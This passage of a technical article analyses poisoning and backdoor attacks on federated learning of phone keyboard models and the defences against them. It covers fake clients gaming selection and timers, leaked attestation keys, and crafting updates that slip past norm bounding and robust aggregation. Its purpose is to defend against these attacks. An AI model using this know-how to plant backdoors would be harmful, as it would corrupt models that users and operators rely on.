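Google's later figures confirm that availability affected who took part. Of the 35.5 million devices available during training of the Japanese keyboard model, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it, for instance because someone unplugged the phone. Daly and colleagues report that the server was more likely to select devices that were available often or at unpopular times. Fake devices that were always available would have both advantages, and no user would interrupt their work.

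Google invited 30 percent more phones than it needed and discarded late reports, so hostile clients that always finished in time could also raise their share of the accepted updates by up to 30 percent, for example from 1 percent to 1.3 percent.

A tampered client could also ignore the reconnection time the 2019 server gave it and check in again immediately, entering many more draws than an honest phone that waited hours.

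Google's later limit on repeated participation had the same weakness. It was mainly a privacy measure, and it relied on a timer on the phone that kept it from taking part again for one to six days. Xu and colleagues state that their privacy guarantee holds for "well-behaved clients". A client that ignores the timer stays in the pool while honest phones wait for their timers to expire.

Their figures for Portugal illustrate the effect. The timer there was set to 48 hours, and at least 54 rounds passed before a phone could return. With 6,500 phones per round, about 351,000 of the 830,000 would have been waiting at any time once training was well under way. That would raise the share of 10,000 fakes among the remaining clients from 1.2 percent to 2 percent, not counting any difference in charging habits.

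Being available more often helps an attacker only up to a point, because an attacker with three clients can never fill more than three places in a round. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) simulated 50 participants with five places per round. Hostile participants relabelled their training pictures, for example from dog to cat. With at least five hostile participants, the share of pictures in the targeted class that the model recognised could fall by more than 20 percentage points when those participants were made more available. With fewer, extra availability made little difference. In a phone fleet, this limit would constrain someone with a handful of hacked phones but not someone with 10,000 emulators.

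Google's new system spreads all the uploads evenly over the training rounds, so a fake client that is always available gets no more places than an honest phone, as long as each client can upload only once. But the fake client's data is now certain to be used, whereas under the old system an available phone had only about a one-in-four chance of contributing. If 10,000 of the 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model had been fake, all 10,000 would have been used in training, making up 0.06 percent of the uploads.

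### Controlling much of a round

Chen and colleagues argue that attack papers exaggerate the risk by placing a fixed number of attackers in every round. They calculate that if the server draws ten clients from a pool of 100, an adversary would have to compromise at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99 percent chance of getting at least four attackers into a round.

A fresh calculation gives 69. The answer is 71 only if the server can draw the same client more than once in a round. Chen and colleagues are still right that such an attacker is implausible. But their target of four in ten is very demanding, especially in a small round, where the number of attackers varies widely around its average. To fill 40 percent of a 300-client round just as reliably, an attacker would need to control about 47 percent of a large pool. Many attacks need far fewer hostile clients. With only ten out of 100, at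 least one is selected in 67 percent of rounds.

Variation between rounds also helps the attacker, who will sometimes control a much larger share of a round than of the population. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani et al., 2024) studies this problem for aggregation rules that need an honest majority. If the server draws ten clients per round from a large pool that is 10 percent hostile, hostile clients have a 36 percent chance of outnumbering honest ones in at least one of 3,000 rounds.

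Allouah and colleagues derive a round size that is large enough to prevent this. Suppose the aggregation rule can tolerate a hostile share a, which must be below one half, and the operator wants to stay within that limit in all T rounds with probability p. It is sufficient that

n ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D

D = a ln(a / m) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) / (1 − m))

D measures how far the tolerated share is from the attacker's share of the population. As the two get closer, D shrinks and each round needs more clients. For 3,000 rounds and a probability of 99 percent, a round needs 11 clients if the attacker has 1 percent of the pool, 27 if it has 10 percent and about 150 if it has 30 percent. Rounds of several hundred clients are therefore safe from a hostile majority unless the attacker controls close to half of the pool.

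A round can still contain more attackers than the operator planned for. If attackers make up 1 percent of the pool, a round of 300 contains three on average. An operator who sets trimmed mean to discard the three highest and three lowest values will face more than three attackers in about 35 percent of rounds. Over 3,000 rounds, the worst round will very probably contain ten or more. To be covered in every round, the operator would have to discard about a dozen values at each end, four times the average number of attackers.

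### Taking part several rounds in a row

Some attacks build up over several rounds, so the number of rounds between the attacker's appearances also matters. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) explains that this wait follows a geometric distribution when the population is large. If the attacker has probability q of getting into a round, the average wait is 1/q rounds. With 300 participants per round, the average is 34 rounds if the attacker controls 0.01 percent of the population and about four if it controls 0.1 percent.

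Experimenters often replace these irregular waits with a fixed schedule, such as one attacker in every tenth round. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) still lists this as one of two usual assumptions, alongside a fixed share of compromised clients. A schedule makes attacks easier to compare but leaves out the uneven gaps. Sun and colleagues put one attacker in every round of 30 clients. Random selection at the same average rate would have left about 36 percent of rounds without an attacker. They tested both scheduled and random selection and found scheduled attacks slightly more effective.

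In their second calculation, Chen and colleagues consider an attack that lasts five rounds. The server again draws ten of 100 clients, so they raise 0.1 to the fifth power and get a probability of 0.001 percent, which they call almost impossible.

That is the chance that the server selects one given client in each of five given rounds. An attacker with several clients needs only one of them to be selected each time, not necessarily the same one. The figures below are new calculations, not results from Chen and colleagues, but they cover the same range as those experiments, one to ten hostile clients.

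| Hostile clients out of 100 | Chance that at least one is in a given round | Chance that at least one is in all five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 67% | 13% |

The attacker also doesn't have to choose the five rounds in advance. With ten hostile clients, it would complete its first five consecutive rounds after about 19 rounds on average. With a single client, it would need about 111,000 rounds, far more than any normal training run.

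In large pools, Chen and colleagues' conclusion holds up better than their calculation. With 300 clients per round, an attacker with a 0.1 percent share of the pool would wait about 1,150 rounds on average to be selected in five consecutive rounds. At 0.01 percent, this would almost certainly never happen. But at 1 percent, the attacker would have a 78 percent chance of being selected in all of any five consecutive rounds.

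When the attacker appears can matter as much as how often. In experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, models recovered after an attack that stopped at round 75 of 200. But if at least one attacker took part in the last round, the final model's accuracy on the targeted class was lower than if none did, by an average of 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on a set of clothing images. One attacker made up a fifth of each round in those experiments but would make up only a three-hundredth of a round of 300 phones, so a single ordinary-sized update would do much less damage in a phone fleet. With 300 phones per round, an attacker who controls 0.1 percent of the population has a 95 percent chance of taking part in at least one of the last ten rounds.

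## Anonymity and the admission of devices

An operator that catches a hostile client in one round needs a way to keep it out of the next. Whether the operator can do this depends on what it knows about its clients, and anonymity can remove three kinds of knowledge.

The operator may not know who owns a client. It may also be unable to link a client's training sessions, so that a phone that trained on Monday appears to be a new client on Thursday. Or it may be unable to see individual updates, as under secure aggregation.

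A system can have one kind of anonymity without the others. Hospitals that use secure aggregation know each other by name, but no one else sees an individual hospital's update. Strangers who train a model under pseudonyms don't reveal their names, but the organiser may see every update and link those sent under the same pseudonym for months.

### What the operator can no longer do

The table shows what an operator has to know for five common safeguards to work.

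| Safeguard | Who owns the client | Which contributions came from the same client | What each update contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client per person | Needed, unless people can prove they are distinct | Not needed | Not needed |
| Exclusion list | Needed only to stop a return under a new name | Needed | Usually needed, to find the culprit |
| Reputation | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Removing past contributions | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
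| Detection from a client's history | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

Some projects give up the first kind of anonymity, like the blockchain-based health-records system mentioned earlier, which checks identities before admitting clients. If an operator keeps pseudonyms, its exclusion list works only as well as new pseudonyms are hard to get, because a banned client can otherwise sign up again. Reputation systems try to get around this by giving newcomers little influence, but nearly every client is a newcomer in a pool like that of Google's 38-day Japanese run, where each phone took part a little more than twice on average.

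Removing past contributions requires the operator to work out whose they were. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, do this after the damage has come to light. Suppose users report that the keyboard always suggests one bank after "my bank is". The server takes that phrase x and the planted answer y, and gives each client i a score:

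sᵢ = − Σ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢₜ

The sum runs over the stored rounds in which the client took part. In round t, wₜ is the shared model, gᵢₜ is the client's update and αₜ is the server's step size. The gradient ∇ℓ points toward making the planted answer less likely, so a client whose updates pushed the opposite way gets a high score. An honest client that often types the bank's name also scores high, so the server calculates a second score with a random input in place of the phrase. Honest clients that often type the name make the model more likely to produce it on inputs in general, so they score high on both, while the attacker scores high mainly on the first.

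This method needs a file of past updates, sorted by client, but Google's 2019 system deliberately kept no log of individual updates. Google could easily afford the storage, since the Japanese run's 19.5 million updates would have filled about 109 terabytes if each had held 1.4 million four-byte numbers.

### Detection from a client's history

An operator that recognises returning clients can also look for odd behaviour during training. The best-known method of this kind is *FLDetector* (2022). It assumes that an honest client's data stays much the same from one round to the next, so its update should change only because the shared model has changed. The server predicts the client's next update as

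predicted gₜ = gₜ₋₁ + H (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where H is an estimate, drawn from recent rounds, of how updates respond to changes in the model. For example, if a client last sent 1.0, the parameter has since risen by 0.5 and H is −0.4, the server expects 0.8. It measures how far each client's actual update is from the prediction and averages this distance over ten rounds. If the averages fall into two distinct groups, it removes the group with the larger errors.

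The experiments had 100 to 300 clients, 28 percent of them malicious, and every client took part in every round, so the server had a complete history for each one. On a phone fleet it would have almost no history, and anonymity is only part of the reason. Google's timer kept a phone away for one to six days after it took part, so no phone that followed the timer would build up ten consecutive rounds, even if every update included its owner's name. The size of the pool therefore rules out this defence even without anonymity. In a group of thirty strangers who train together every day, by contrast, the history would exist, and only a ban on linking contributions would stop the organiser from using it.

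Jia and colleagues point out that *FLDetector* also can't detect data poisoning, because a client that trains properly on bad data is just as predictable as an honest one. No amount of linking can fix this, so the paid crowd from the earlier example would pass. The method can also flag honest clients by mistake. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, criticize detection methods in general for often flagging large numbers of them.

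In their alternative, SafeFL, the server creates artificial training examples from the sequence of shared models, then checks how well each client's model does on them. Because SafeFL doesn't use a client's history, it would still work if clients were unlinkable, though not if secure aggregation hid their models. But one of its two versions treats a client as honest only if its model's error is below the median, so it rejects about half of the clients even when none is hostile.

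### Checking the device instead of the person

Google accepted these losses in 2019, when Bonawitz and colleagues chose attestation instead of asking users to log in.

1. The server sends the phone a fresh random number, called a challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. The app asks the phone's secure hardware to create a new pair of keys. The private key stays inside the hardware.
3. The hardware writes a certificate for the new key. It contains the challenge, the type of hardware, the state in which the phone started up and the identity of the app that asked. The hardware signs the certificate with its attestation key.
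4. The phone sends the server this certificate and the chain of certificates that vouch for it, which ends in a root certificate belonging to Google.
5. The server checks each signature, looks up each certificate in Google's list of revoked ones and compares the contents with what a genuine phone running the genuine app should report.

The server must check the phone's certificate chain itself, because a compromised phone could approve its own certificate. According to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, a valid chain shows that the key is in hardware that Google believes to be secure and that the key has the properties described in the certificate. From those properties, the server can conclude that the phone started an approved operating system and that the right app made the request.

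A phone's attestation certificate does not rule out malware that got in after the phone started. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection to attestation on servers, where a proof taken at the start of a job shows only that the job began in a known state. The phone's certificate also contains no information about the text stored by the app, which a person, a script or a paid typist may have entered.

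Attestation also does not limit how many phones one person can own, so a content farm can pass it. It does mean that each fake client requires a physical phone instead of a free copy of a program. If a used phone that passes the check costs $50, the 830 devices that make up 0.1 percent of the Portuguese keyboard pool cost about $41,500. That would deter a prankster, but a marketing department or an intelligence service could afford it. Reaching the same share of a pool of ten million would require about 10,000 phones, at a cost of about $500,000.

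### Leaked keys and the change of system on Android

These prices hold only if attestation keys stay secret. For years, manufacturers installed these keys in the factory. Barnes and Willden (2019) explain in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to put a Google-supplied key on each device, and that Google might later have to revoke some of them.

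Many phones share each attestation key to protect their users' anonymity. If each phone had its own key, that key would be a permanent serial number that any app's server could recognise. Android's compatibility rules suggest sharing a key among 100,000 phones of the same model. Because keys are shared, a server can't determine whether a thousand attestations signed with one key came from a thousand phones or from one machine with a stolen copy of the key.

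Such thefts have happened. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how some manufacturers failed to protect the files (keyboxes) that hold these keys. Google forbids manufacturers from leaving the keys unencrypted on phones they sell, but it can't fully automate the check, so it relies partly on their assurances. People who modify their phones now trade leaked keys in online marketplaces.

Google publishes a revocation list and, according to Android Developers, normally adds a leaked key within several days of discovering it. It may wait longer if the affected phones can receive new keys first, or if revocation would affect many people. When Google revokes a shared key, every honest phone that depends on it fails the check too. This matters little for a training run, since the operator can do without 100,000 phones, but it is a serious problem for a bank whose customers can't log in.

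A-SIT Plus, which makes software for checking attestations, thinks that leaked keys have surprisingly little effect on most services. They are poorly suited to mass malware, because the attacker needs a steady supply of unrevoked keys and has to avoid using any of them too heavily. They are most useful to someone who controls the device. An operator of fake clients in federated learning controls all its own machines but also wants thousands of them, and heavy use of a stolen key reveals that it was stolen.

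Community reports suggest that a traded key typically lasts from a few days to a couple of weeks. In Google's older 38-day training run, a key that lasted ten days would have covered about a quarter of the rounds. The newer system collected all its Japanese examples in about six days, so the same key could outlast the whole collection. If the newer system relied on phone attestation, the operator would need to record which key attested each upload in order to discard bad uploads before training.

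Google's long-term solution is to stop installing keys in factories. With Remote Key Provisioning, introduced with Android 12, the factory records only the public half of a phone's key, and the phone later downloads short-lived attestation certificates over the internet. Google said it made the change to let phones recover after a compromise and to tighten supply chain security (Android Developers Blog, 2022). Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method, which lets Google revoke one phone's key without affecting any others. However, Google's provisioning service has to recognise individual phones, even if the servers that check their certificates do not.

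The new method also has a new root certificate, which began signing in February 2026. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* confirms that remotely provisioned phones have used it exclusively since April 10. Older phones with factory keys still use the old root. An operator that missed the change would therefore reject the newest phones while still accepting those with factory keys, which are more likely to leak.

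Operators can require remote provisioning from everyone, but this would exclude many people with older phones. Even the normal check excludes some honest users. Phones that launched before Android 7.0 typically sign with a key published in Android's source code, so a server has to ignore their attestations. Phones without Google's apps have no certificate from Google.

Apple's counterpart is App Attest. An app creates a key in the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, and Apple's servers certify that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. Apple makes its own phones, so it doesn't have to distribute keys among dozens of manufacturers, the source of Android's leaks. But Apple warns developers that App Attest can't reliably identify a phone with a compromised operating system.

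Excluding a device normally requires recognising it, but Apple's DeviceCheck service offers a small exception. It stores two bits per device for each developer, and these bits survive if the user reinstalls the app. A developer could set one of them to mean "banned" and check it the next time the phone connects, without learning which phone it is. The developer would still have to notice the bad behaviour while the phone was connected.

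### One contribution per device per day

Anonymous credentials extend this idea. One party, which may know the device, issues tokens, and another accepts them without being able to tell which device received which token. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published such a scheme, called Privacy Pass, in 2024. Websites can use it to admit visitors who have passed a check elsewhere, and it would suit a training server equally well.

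Suppose the operator wants to allow each phone one contribution per day. On Tuesday, the exchange goes like this.

1. The phone shows the issuer, by attestation, that it is genuine. The issuer checks that it hasn't served this phone today and adds it to Tuesday's list.
2. The phone picks a random number as its token and disguises it with a second random number.
3. The issuer signs the disguised token with a key that it uses only on Tuesday.
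4. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original token.
5. When the phone contributes to a round, it presents the token and signature. The training server checks the signature, makes sure that nobody has used the token before and records it.
6. At midnight, the issuer and the server delete their lists and Tuesday's key expires.

The disguise works through arithmetic with remainders. In a toy example of the Privacy Pass version based on RSA signatures, everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer's public exponent is 3 and its secret exponent is 7. The phone's token is 5 and its disguise is 2, so it computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer computes 7⁷ and returns the remainder, 28. The phone divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. The training server checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, which matches the token.

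The issuer has seen 7 and 28, while the server has seen 5 and 14. Even if they share these numbers, they can't link the two pairs, because a different phone with token 10 and disguise 16 would also have sent a 7. Real tokens use numbers of more than 600 digits so that nobody can work out the secret exponent.

Several practical details can undo this protection. The issuer can't see what it signs, so it can't check a date written in the token, and the key has to indicate the date instead. All phones must then use the same key, because an issuer that gave one phone a special key could later recognise that phone's token. Timing also identifies a phone that spends a token a second after fetching it, and the phone's network address may do the same.

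In the first step, the issuer has to recognise a phone that asks again so that it serves each phone only once. This is difficult because Android's shared keys are designed to prevent such recognition, and a reinstalled app can create a new key of its own. The issuer needs a more stable identifier, and the company that provisions the phone's keys is best placed to provide one.

Tokens would also stop tampered phones from gaining an advantage by ignoring the timer in Google's keyboard training. In the earlier Portuguese example, a token valid for one contribution every 48 hours would cut the fakes' share from 2 percent back to about 1.2 percent. The server should mark a token as used only when it accepts a contribution, because it turns most phones away at check-in and those phones would otherwise lose their turn. A tampered phone could therefore keep entering draws until the server picks it.

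Because the limit applies to devices rather than people, a content farm with 10,000 phones would still receive 10,000 tokens. Tokens also don't restore the safeguards that depend on history, so if a backdoor is discovered in June, nobody can tell which phone planted it in May. Cryptographers have designed credentials that let a client prove it didn't make any of the contributions on a blocklist, but someone has to identify the bad contribution first.

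### AnoFel and its costs

*AnoFel* (Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi, 2025) builds anonymity into federated learning. It is designed to hide even the fact that someone took part, since joining a study of patients with a particular disease can reveal a diagnosis.

In AnoFel, a trusted source such as a hospital or a device manufacturer first certifies each client's dataset. The client posts a sealed fingerprint of the dataset on a public bulletin board, with a zero-knowledge proof that an approved source signed the data. The proof reveals neither the source nor the data. In each round, the client posts an encrypted update with a zero-knowledge proof that it owns one of the registered fingerprints. A committee sums the encrypted updates, adds noise for differential privacy and decrypts only the total. Nobody can link an update to a registration or to another round.

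AnoFel's running overhead for clients is moderate. With 512 clients and a model of 832,000 parameters, joining took less than three seconds. Each round took about eight seconds, 46 percent of which was AnoFel's overhead. But Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi measured this on a workstation with a 64-thread processor and a separate graphics card, and a phone would be much slower.

Encryption also makes the updates much larger. Each client downloaded a 1.6-megabyte model and uploaded 124 megabytes, a large upload for a volunteer's home connection. The committee needed about 504 seconds per round for 512 clients, and this time grew almost in proportion to the number of clients. At that rate, a round of 6,500 phones would take about 1.7 hours, while rounds in Google's 2019 system took two or three minutes. The committee's times exclude delays from the bulletin board, which the experiments only simulated.

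AnoFel depends on the certificates to defend against poisoning. A hospital can sign its patients' records, and a fitness tracker's manufacturer could sign its readings, but nobody can vouch for what people type on their keyboards. The main design also assumes that registered clients follow the training procedure. The proof in each round shows that the sender is registered, not that it computed the update from its certified data.

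A dishonest client could even submit several updates in one round, because each submission uses a fresh signing key and the proof doesn't show that the client hasn't already submitted one. One remedy would be to make each client derive a tag from its secret key and the round number. A client's updates would then share a tag within a round, but its tags from different rounds would look unrelated. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi discuss extensions for malicious clients separately, but the timings above are for the basic design.

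### Personhood, deposits and attested training

Operators could also require something other than a genuine device. The options differ in how much they burden an attacker and which honest people they exclude.

| Requirement | What an extra client costs the attacker | Honest users it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine device | A phone, or a share of a stolen key | Owners of old phones and phones without Google's apps |
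| Proof of personhood | Another person's cooperation | People who can't reach a registration point or won't give biometric data |
| A deposit | Interest on the money, plus the deposit itself if caught | People without spare money, and nearly all casual users |
| Attested training | A way to poison the data before training starts | Owners of devices without suitable secure hardware |

Proof of personhood aims to give each person exactly one credential, without necessarily recording a name. World ID, for example, scans a person's iris with a special device and checks that the same eye hasn't registered before. Other schemes hold meetings at the same time in many places, because nobody can attend two at once. Some rely on puzzles that only humans can solve, an approach that seems likely to fail as AI improves.

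Combined with anonymous tokens, a working proof-of-personhood scheme would restore the per-person limit that anonymity removes. This would stop a content farm, but not a paid crowd or someone who buys credentials from people who have no use for them. The scheme would also burden honest users, who are unlikely to travel to an iris scanner for slightly better word suggestions.

A deposit costs an attacker only the lost interest if the attacker gets the money back. If each client must deposit $10, an attacker with 10,000 clients ties up $100,000, which costs about $520 over a 38-day training run at 5 percent annual interest. The operator can keep a deposit only if it can show which client misbehaved, so it must be able to see individual updates and recognize a bad one. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so a deposit becomes little more than a small entrance fee, but it still turns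 away most ordinary users.

Normal attestation shows which app is running, while attested training aims to prove that the app trained the model correctly. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present one such system, Sentinel, in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*. Sentinel adds checkpoints to the training code. A recorder in the device's secure hardware logs the path the program takes and monitors important values such as the training data, the learning rate and the model's parameters. It then signs the log together with the update and a fresh challenge. The server discards any update whose log departs from the expected path.

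On Raspberry Pi computers, Sentinel's recorder added about 9 to 20 percent to training time and less than 1 percent to memory use, and the server checked each log in a few milliseconds. In simulations with 100 clients, backdoors never worked against Sentinel but succeeded on 36 to 80 percent of triggered inputs under trimmed mean. This is weaker evidence than a perfect score suggests, because the test attacks redirected the program to a malicious training routine or overwrote its updates, which are exactly the violations the recorder is designed to detect.

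Sentinel would rule out the invented −9 from the toy example. It can also detect changes made to the training data after the program loaded it, but not whether the data was genuine in the first place. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly defend against attackers with physical access, for instance to a device's sensors. The server also receives each client's update with a report signed by that device, so Sentinel as described gives up two privacy protections, secure aggregation and unlinkability.

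An attacker who steals a signing key could forge the logs as well. Guo and colleagues address this risk on cloud servers, where researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted execution environments. Their system therefore keeps the attestation key in a part of the hardware that software can't read, and it signs a separate record of the inputs, code and output for each training step. The system slowed the training of compute-intensive models by less than 10 percent, but it runs on specialised cloud hardware, so it suits a consortium better than a fleet of phones.

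Google's current keyboard system runs training on Google's own servers, so it gets much of the benefit of attested training without requiring it on phones.

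## Telling hostile updates from unusual honest ones

Attestation and credentials keep out some attackers, but they don't stop malware on an approved phone or a person paid to type malicious text. If the server can read individual updates, it can also ignore or shrink those that look wrong. But honest users' phones hold different data. If most phones training a keyboard model hold English text and one user writes in Cornish, that user's honest update may look as odd as an attacker's.

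*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with photographs. Cat owners' phones and dog owners' phones produce very different updates, but the operator wants one model that recognises both animals. Attackers can choose what their updates look like. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defence may discard honest updates as outliers because they are so scattered, and accept well-made hostile updates as honest because they form a tight group.

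### Four rules and a rare language

Robust aggregation rules change the plain average so that a few bad updates can't control it.

The median rule takes the middle of the values that clients sent for each parameter. If more than half of the clients are honest, the median lies within the range of the honest values. Trimmed mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest values before averaging, also stays within that range if at most k clients in the round are hostile.

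Krum compares whole updates and keeps only one. The operator chooses f, the number of hostile clients to plan for, and the server gives each of the n clients a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

The sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to client i's update, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server applies only the lowest-scoring update to the shared model. Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so most clients must be honest, and it works best when honest updates are close together. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead of using one.

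Norm bounding shortens updates to the limit C without trying to identify attackers, and relies on honest clients to outweigh whatever hostile influence remains.

Suppose nine phones train a model with one parameter. Six belong to speakers of the main language and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Two belong to speakers of a rare language and send −1.0 and −1.2, because their text moves the parameter in the other direction. The ninth phone is hostile and sends −9. The average of the eight honest updates is 0.48. The operator plans for two hostile clients, so k = f = 2, and sets C to 1.5.

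| Rule | Result | Effect on the two rare-language speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.58 | Both count in full, as does the attacker |
| Median | 0.90 | Both count only as "below the middle" |
| Trimmed mean | 0.54 | One is discarded along with the attacker |
| Krum | 1.00 | Both are ignored |
| Norm bounding | 0.26 | Both count in full, and the attacker counts as −1.5 |

All four robust rules keep the attacker from reversing the model's progress. But under the median, the result would be the same if the rare-language speakers had sent −100. Krum gives the winning phone a score of 0.1 and the rare-language speakers about 15 and 18, so it cannot select them. Norm bounding keeps their contributions intact but lets the attacker pull the average down by nearly half.

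If the attacker sends −1.1 instead of −9, its update lies between the updates from the two rare-language speakers. Then no rule that uses only these nine numbers can remove the attacker and keep both speakers.

Differences between honest clients can ruin training under some defences, even without an attacker. Panda and colleagues simulated 100,000 devices, each holding pictures from a single class. With no hostile clients, the model reached 90 percent accuracy under plain averaging, 88 percent under norm bounding and 81 percent under trimmed mean. It reached only 10 percent, no better than guessing, under the median and Krum. Krum repeatedly based the whole model update on one device with pictures from only one class. Data on real phones is rarely this uniform, so this is close to a worst case.

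Attackers can make hostile updates harder to tell from honest ones by making them similar to one another. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh gave each of ten honest clients pictures of a different handwritten digit, then added fake clients that all held the same false data. The fake clients' updates were closer together than the honest ones, so Multi-Krum discarded honest updates and kept fake ones, even though the server knew exactly how many clients were fake.

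### Comparing updates with trusted data

A server that has some clean data of its own doesn't have to rely on the majority. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset in each round and obtains its own update, Δ₀. It then gives each client a trust score based on direction:

Sᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀))

The cosine is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server rescales every client's update to the length of Δ₀ and takes an average weighted by the trust scores:

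change = Σ Sᵢ (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖) Δᵢ / Σ Sᵢ

FLTrust can work even if most clients are hostile, because updates that point away from Δ₀ get no weight. But it assumes the clean data resemble honest clients' data. If the operator in the nine-phone example collects clean text only in the main language, Δ₀ is positive, and both rare-language speakers and the attacker get a score of zero. The effect is less extreme in a model with millions of parameters, where two honest updates rarely point in exactly opposite directions.

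Mouri and colleagues tested how the choice of clean data affects accuracy by using 100 clean examples of shopping records and varying the proportion that came from a single class. When that proportion rose from 10 to 90 percent, accuracy without an attack fell from 74 to 60 percent, and the further loss caused by their own attack grew from 9 to 17 points. In their main experiments, they drew the clean examples at random from the training data, which an operator can't do if the data stays on people's phones.

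Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 17 defences against 15 attacks. The table shows the percentage of handwritten digits that their models recognised, averaged over the model poisoning attacks. Clients held similar mixes of digits in the even data and different mixes in the uneven data.

| Aggregation rule | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71 | 47 |
| Krum | 70 | 46 |
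| Trimmed mean | 73 | 40 |
| Median | 92 | 52 |
| Norm bounding | 83 | 62 |
| FLTrust | 95 | 88 |

With uneven data, Krum and trimmed mean did worse than no defence. Only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80 percent across all the model poisoning tests with uneven data. The test conditions favoured FLTrust, because every client took part in every round and FLTrust's clean data matched the clients' data.

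EnCAgg uses known honest clients in place of clean data, and needs at least two of them. The server reduces all updates to the two directions in which they vary most, then uses the distance between known honest clients to decide how close two updates must be to count as neighbours. It keeps the group that fits the known honest clients. To recover scattered honest updates, a small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of that group, and the server readmits stray updates that these points connect to the group. A phone maker could use its employees' phones as the known honest clients. But if no employee writes in Cornish, a Cornish speaker's update would still need the artificial points to reach far enough to connect it to the group.

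### What norm bounding guarantees

Norm bounding can't tell an attacker from a Cornish speaker, but it comes with a limit on the attacker's influence that doesn't depend on telling them apart. Suppose the server draws n clients per round, of which A are hostile, bounds every update to length C and computes

new w = w + (η / n) Σ Δᵢ

where η is now the server's step size. The length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths, so the hostile updates together move the model by at most η A C / n. If each place in the round goes to an attacker with probability m, then A is m × n on average, and the expected movement per round is at most

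η (m n) C / n = η m C

Over T rounds, the expected total length of the attackers' direct contribution is therefore at most **ηTmC**. The round size n cancels out.

For example, with 3,000 rounds, an attacker share of 0.1 percent, C = 1.5 and η = 1, the limit is 3,000 × 0.001 × 1.5 = 4.5. The attacker could achieve as much in three rounds made up entirely of its own clients. The actual number of places it fills varies, but only slightly over a whole run. With 300 clients per round, it fills about 900 of the 900,000 places, usually give or take about 30.

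The share m is the fraction of places in rounds held by hostile clients, so it rises if they are available more often than honest phones. The server must weight clients equally, or a client that claims 96 batches could exceed its limit by a factor of 96.

The limit also covers only the attackers' direct contribution. Once a hostile update has moved the model, honest clients start the next round from a different place and compute different updates, which Panda and colleagues call propagation error. In the example, the attackers can push the model by 0.0015 per round on average. If honest training undid 1 percent of the accumulated displacement each round, the total would level off at 0.15. If each displacement instead grew by 0.1 percent per round, the total would reach about 29, more than six times the direct limit. These rates are invented, but they show how much the total depends on how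 honest clients respond.

Panda and colleagues derive a worst-case limit that includes this effect. It grows exponentially with the total of the server's steps, and the base of the exponential increases with the number of parameters. For a realistic model, the limit is far too large to be reassuring, though it may be much larger than anything that happens in practice.

### Small changes and rare inputs

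Even a small total displacement can be enough for a backdoor. If the parameters move by a small vector δ, the score s that the model gives to a possible answer for an input x changes by approximately

∇s(x) · δ

For a displacement δ of limited length, the attacker raises the score s(x) most by moving in exactly the direction of ∇s(x), which raises it by ‖∇s(x)‖ × ‖δ‖. If ∇s(x) has length 2, a displacement of 0.5 raises the score by 1, which may be enough to put the attacker's answer ahead of the correct one. A backdoor on a rare input only has to overcome the few clients that hold similar inputs, whereas an untargeted attack has to damage predictions that nearly every honest client is working to improve.

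The paid crowd in the earlier keyboard example had this advantage because it outnumbered the honest users of its phrase ten to one. Fung and colleagues observed the same effect on a small scale. Only one of their ten honest clients held pictures of the digit 1, and under plain averaging, fake clients that labelled 1s as 7s became much more successful once they outnumbered that client. An attacker who makes up updates gains further influence by devoting each one entirely to the backdoor, while most of an honest phone's update reflects other text.

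Between 2019 and 2020, researchers argued about whether norm bounding, which limits the length of each update, could stop backdoors. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues had shown that a single client could replace the shared model with a backdoored one by multiplying its update by roughly the number of participants. Norm bounding removes that advantage, and Sun, Kairouz and colleagues reported in 2019 that it could suppress backdoors without harming the model's normal performance. Wang and colleagues replied in 2020 with *Attack of the Tails*. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, its two main ideas are to choose inputs that rarely appear in normal data and to train the hostile update to stay within the length limit from the start. For a model that reads modern handwritten digits, such inputs could be digits from historical documents.

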